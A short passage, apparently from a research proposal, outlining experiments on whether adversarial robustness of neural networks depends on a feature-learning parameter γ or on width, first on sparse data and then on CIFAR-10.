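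Sparse data would be a good first task because the right features are known. If robustness depends on whether features are fixed or learned, robust test error should vary strongly with γ and hardly at all with width, once there are enough neurons to cover every feature. If robustness depends on width, the error should change with width in the same way at every γ. If extra neurons increase the error only when γ is small, fixed features would be the likely cause. Repeating the experiment on CIFAR-10 with the same widths and values of γ, and with stronger attacks at test time than in training, would show whether the pattern extends to images.
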